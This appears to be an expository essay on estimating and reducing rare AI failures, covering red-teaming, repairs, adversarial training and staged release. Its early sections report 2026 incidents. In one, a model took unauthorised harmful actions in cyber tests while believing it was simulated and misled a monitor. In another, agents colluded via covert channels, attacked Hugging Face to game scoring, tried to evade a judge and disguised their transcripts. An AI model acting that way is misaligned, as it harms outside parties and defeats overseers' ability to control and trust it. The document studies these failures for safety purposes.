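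Anthropic's pre-release audits were supposed to detect misaligned behaviour, but they had given no warning of anything this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. In the race between testing and deployment to find failures, a test with access to the outside world also counts as a deployment, and this failure reached the outside world before the developer noticed it.

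The frequency of the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. The first search turned up six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500 transcripts. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic simulated its own worst incident, the same model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the first covers several models and the simulation used an automated auditor that was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But a developer who used any one of them to estimate the failure probability in another setting could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

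The incidents also show that a model can behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model largely continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In the simulated version, two newer models took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

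Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the AISI case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. It is less clear whether the newer models have really improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behaviour.

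The model's reasoning misled a judge as well. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm. A developer therefore has reason to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

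### Agents that found one another

The largest of the 2026 incidents began when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The company meant to keep each agent isolated. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

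Many of these agents had exercises that the testers didn't know were impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents believed that a judge would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer, and they were trying to get around it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

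Here, too, the test caused the harm. Redwood Research notes, from OpenAI's own account, that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. The investigation didn't cover that period, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on these early signs.

A test of one agent at a time would probably have missed this failure. The race formula treats queries as independent, but one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. Such conditions are hard to reproduce. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack in which an agent could find notes left by others. None of the eight production Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. The production models' results are mildly reassuring about those models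 in that simulation, but they are little evidence of how a thousand agents would behave when working together for days.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions, though only on a small scale. A judge that trusted those transcripts would have been judging events that never happened. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

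The obvious precaution is to isolate tests. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic has added monitors that stop a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. But isolation can make a test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise as a test. Simulated tools are the best compromise so far, as long as testers keep checking them against real records.

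### Would a higher risk have shown up?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It acknowledges limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They call their review relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal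 version of the report, without wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR says nothing was removed and its conclusions did not change.

Their doubt affects how much a pass should reassure us. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that a safe model always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests have a 90% chance of catching a dangerous model, but only to about 9% if they have a 10% chance of catching one.

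## Repairing what is found and releasing in steps

Finding a failure prevents harm only if the developer then repairs the model well. The medical model's overdose has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per query, so a billion queries would produce about 100 overdoses. If the repair removes 90% of that probability, a billion queries would still produce about 10. To reduce the chance of even one overdose in a billion queries to 1%, the repair would have to remove 99.99%.

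If the red team finds the failure with probability D, and the repair then removes a share c of its probability, the expected number of failures in n deployment queries is

$$np\,(1-Dc)$$

With D at 95% and c at 90%, the model still recommends about 14.5 overdoses. A perfect search (D = 100%) would lower this number to 10, but a better repair (c = 99%) with D still at 95% would lower it to about 6.

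Failures that a repair misses are hard to find. Suppose the red team found the overdose through one odd way of writing a unit, and the developer trains the model on the team's queries. When the team reruns them, the model answers them all correctly. Any remaining overdoses come from notations that nobody on the team wrote, so the amplification factor for these failures may be close to zero.

To measure a repair's coverage, the developer needs failing queries that played no part in the repair. Suppose the developer has 30 of these, drawn at random from the deployment queries that used to fail, and the model now handles all of them. By the rule of three, the repair missed at most about 10% of the queries that used to fail. Showing that it missed at most 0.01% would take 30,000 queries.

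Some field data on repairs come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to break into one another's accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the game's records from 2023 and 2024 and found that after a player changed a broken defence, the success rate of attacks from the same family fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. The repairs helped but fell far short of full coverage, even though each family consisted of similarly worded attacks, which should be the easiest to cover.

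The game showed players the attacks made on them, which also taught them to attack. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had never received. A developer that publishes a working attack before repairing the model may therefore make the failure more common.

### What a repair does to earlier tests

A repair can also cause new failures. If training the medical model to handle odd units makes it misread a common unit once in five million queries, the total overdose probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Another test of 100,000 ordinary queries would have only a 2% chance of showing the new failure.

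Strictly, then, the old tests were run on a model that no longer exists, and how much we can still learn from them depends on how much has changed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each failed to refuse some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text) and differed only in the order of the later training examples, their failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of the pairs that shared pretraining, but in only 27% of the pairs that did not.

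So a developer that repeats only the later training can probably reuse much of its knowledge of common failures, though it should rerun a broad set of attacks and not just the one that worked best before. But these models differed by chance, whereas a repair changes the training on purpose. Chang and colleagues also drew only 20 answers per prompt, too few to measure failures that occur once in ten million queries.

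*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. On the example's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubt about the comparison remains. The car stays the same in this example, but a retrained model has changed. Its developer would need a reason to be 90% confident that the repair had made nothing worse, and the repair's success on the failure it targeted is not enough.

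In 1997, Littlewood and Wright proposed a rule for testing after a failure has been fixed, which keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing. This is stricter than discarding the earlier results and starting the test again, which may seem cautious enough. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example where the assessor wants a 99% chance that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor initially treats every failure probability as equally likely, this takes 4,602 tests with no failures. Under the rule, one failure raises the total to 9,229, and each further failure adds about 4,600. Even if the first failure came on the last of the 4,602 tests, the rule would require 4,627 more, slightly more than starting again.

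Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption about equally likely probabilities, keeping only what it implies for three broad ranges. In one version, the requirement rises to 46,861 tests if none fail and 52,320 if one does. For some starting beliefs, no amount of failure-free testing is enough after a single failure. The rule is too strict if the repair worked, but it protects a developer who wrongly believes it did.

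### Training on failures or on the estimate

The usual way to repair a model is adversarial training. The developer searches for inputs that produce bad outputs, trains the model to respond well to them, and searches again. Wu and Hilton argue that this is a special case of estimating the failure probability and then adjusting the model to lower the estimate.

To see why, take an importance-sampling estimate from n queries xᵢ with weights w(xᵢ). Write e_θ(x) for the elicitation probability of a query when the model has parameters θ. The estimate and its gradient, which shows how to change the parameters, are

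$$\hat p(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,e_\theta(x_i),\qquad \nabla\hat p=\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,e_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla\log e_\theta(x_i)$$

A query on which the model practically never fails has an e_θ near zero and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The model therefore learns only from failures that the search has found, as in adversarial training, but the weights direct most of the training towards failures that users will often meet.

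An estimate of the failure probability that extrapolates from the model's internal activity doesn't need a failing input, so training the model to lower that estimate could in principle repair failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to develop such estimators, but they didn't train a model this way.

Training could make the estimate wrong instead of making the model safe. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, treats two parts of the model's activity as independent. If a failure needs both parts to be large, training could make each part large less often while making both large whenever either is. The estimate would then fall even though the failure remained. A developer using this method should check the result with an estimator that was not used in the training.

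Latent adversarial training lies between these two approaches. It searches for changes to the model's internal activity that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when inputs that cause the failure are hard to find. But some of the changes may not correspond to any input a user could send, so the training may repair failures that can't occur.

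### Repairs against attacks nobody has tried yet

Work before 2025 gave little reason to expect that a repair for one kind of attack would protect against another. Citing studies from 2019 and 2024, Wu and Hilton describe transfer between search methods as generally weak, so a model trained against the inputs one method finds may still fail on the inputs another finds.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting that some attacks will succeed and repairing the system quickly after each one. For each of six attack strategies, they had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on one successful example. They then trained a filter, which checks requests before they reach the main model, to block the examples and their variations. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies, and by 93.6%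 when they used versions of the strategies that the filter had not been trained on.

The variations made the filter much more effective. With only the original examples, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the variations. The filter also blocked slightly more harmless requests than before.

These are impressive results from so few examples, but 93.6% is close to the 90% repair of the overdose. A failure that would have occurred 100 times would still occur about six times. Even the 99.6% repair leaves 0.4 expected failures, or a 33% chance of at least one. The unseen versions were also modifications of strategies already covered by the examples used to build the filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how the repairs work may be able to design new attacks that evade them.

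More recent work aims at attacks that differ more from known ones. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 conference paper, acknowledges that adversarial training often fails on newly developed jailbreaks, but argues that most new jailbreaks recombine a common set of tactics. It extracts these tactics from known attacks and reports that training models on varied combinations of them gave strong protection against unseen attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support*, also from 2026, finds that defences which adjust a model's internal activity fail on unseen attacks when they depend on a fixed set of examples. It proposes simulating the activity of a jailbroken model instead, without using any particular attack.

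The evidence has therefore shifted from weak transfer towards good transfer among related attacks. If *Adversarial Déjà Vu* is right about tactics, a red team should give the developer ten different kinds of failure rather than a thousand examples of one. It is less clear that this helps with accidents, because someone like a parent who writes a dose in an unusual unit isn't using a known attack tactic.

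### Releasing in stages

If some failures will survive both the search and the repairs, the developer can limit the damage by releasing the model to a few users first. Aircraft makers have long faced the same problem. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, while testing before certification might include only about 1,000. Those tests can't show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole working life, but they may give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for six months. That experience can then support flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

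Releasing in steps gives less assurance when the stages grow quickly. If n queries pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. A next stage of 10n queries could then produce about 30 failures and still be consistent with the earlier results. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in that stage is 1 in 11. For a 95% chance, the next stage could be no larger than about 5% of all the queries so far.

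Developers who want to grow faster need some confidence from elsewhere. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much. Let P be the probability, judged before release, that the failure cannot happen at all, and let the next stage be k times as large as all use so far. If the failure can happen, let y be the chance that it would have stayed hidden until now. After a clean record, the chance of a failure in the next stage is then

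$$\frac{(1-P)\,(y-y^{1+k})}{P+(1-P)\,y}$$

The developer doesn't know y, so the method uses the value that gives the highest risk. For a tenfold stage this is about 0.8, which describes a failure just rare enough to have probably escaped notice. These are the values of P that give a 95% chance of a clean next stage:

| Next stage, compared with all use so far | Confidence needed before release |
|---|---|
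| 4% as large | 7% |
| 20% as large | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

When a stage expands use tenfold, the clean record raises the developer's confidence by only about two percentage points. The increase is much larger when the stages are small. The developer also has to count queries instead of days, because a month of use by a thousand people may amount to a few minutes of public traffic.

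A language model that samples its answers gives almost every output some chance of occurring, so it is too strong to claim that a failure cannot happen. Bishop and colleagues allow a weaker claim, that the failure is too rare to matter during the next stage, but the developer still has to justify it. Their method assumes that the system doesn't change, and under the weaker claim, a single accident removes all the confidence gained. They add that repairs to machine-learning systems might just make the failure rate go up and down without clearly improving.

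### When monitoring and rollback are enough

Thirty possible failures may be acceptable if the developer would stop after the first few. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that it can be tolerable to deploy a system whose risk is uncertain, provided that feedback after release can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly. How quickly depends on two quantities. If monitoring notices a share s of failures, and users send d more queries between the first alarm and the rollback, the expected number of failures is at most about

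$$\frac1s+pd$$

After 100 million clean queries, the upper bound on p is 3 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, a release stage of a billion queries would produce about 30 failures on average. If monitoring catches half of all failures and the developer withdraws the model within 10 million queries of the first catch, the average falls to about 2.3. If monitoring catches only one failure in 20, about 16 will occur on average before anyone notices or the stage ends.

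Delay can do just as much harm. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, each hour between alarm and rollback would allow about three more failures. Noticing a problem can take far longer than an hour, as with the January break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August.

Rolling back also helps only if the previous version is safer. Two versions built on the same pretrained model may share many failures, as the 0.984 correlation suggests. In that case the developer has to restrict the product or switch it off.

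None of this prevents the first failure. The chance of at least one failure in a given number of queries is the same whether the developer releases the model all at once or in stages. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring on each query, and the stages are 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion queries, it has about a 90% chance of not appearing in the first three stages, and then a 63% chance of appearing in the fourth.

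A rollback after the first report may be good enough when the failure is a wrong dose that a pharmacist would catch. It comes too late if the first failure gives someone the missing step for a weapon or deletes records that have no backup. Peng and colleagues likewise say that rapid repair may be inadequate on its own when a single output can do substantial harm. Rapid repair works better when an attacker needs a long series of harmful answers, because the developer can interrupt the series. If the developer has published the model's weights, rollback is impossible because the developer can't take back the copies.

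### A warning before the first failure

To act before harm occurs, the developer needs a signal that rises while the model still gives safe answers. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries users have sent so far. The developer can then use the extreme-value forecast to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

In the earlier worked example, the line fitted to 1,000 queries predicted that the highest elicitation probability would be 0.1 at 10,000 queries. A developer who wanted to stop at 0.1 would therefore know after 1,000 queries that it had about 9,000 left. But 0.1 would be a poor threshold, because the chance of at least one failure has reached 43% by 10,000 queries. An alarm set at 0.01 would go off after about 1,000 queries.

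Tracking live queries also lets the developer check whether the line stays straight as the deployment grows. Differences between testing and use matter less because the queries come from real users.

The main difficulty is that sampling many answers to every live query takes a lot of computing. A developer could reduce this by scoring one query in 1,000. The highest probability it saw would then come from a sample a thousand times smaller than the real traffic, and the forecast would have to extrapolate across that gap, the largest that Jones and colleagues tested. They suggest monitoring as a natural extension of their method but did not try it on a live system.

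The warning also depends on risk building up gradually across queries. If the model handles every familiar unit correctly but always misreads one odd notation, the highest elicitation probability stays near zero until a user writes that notation. It then jumps to 1, so the warning would come at the same time as the overdose.
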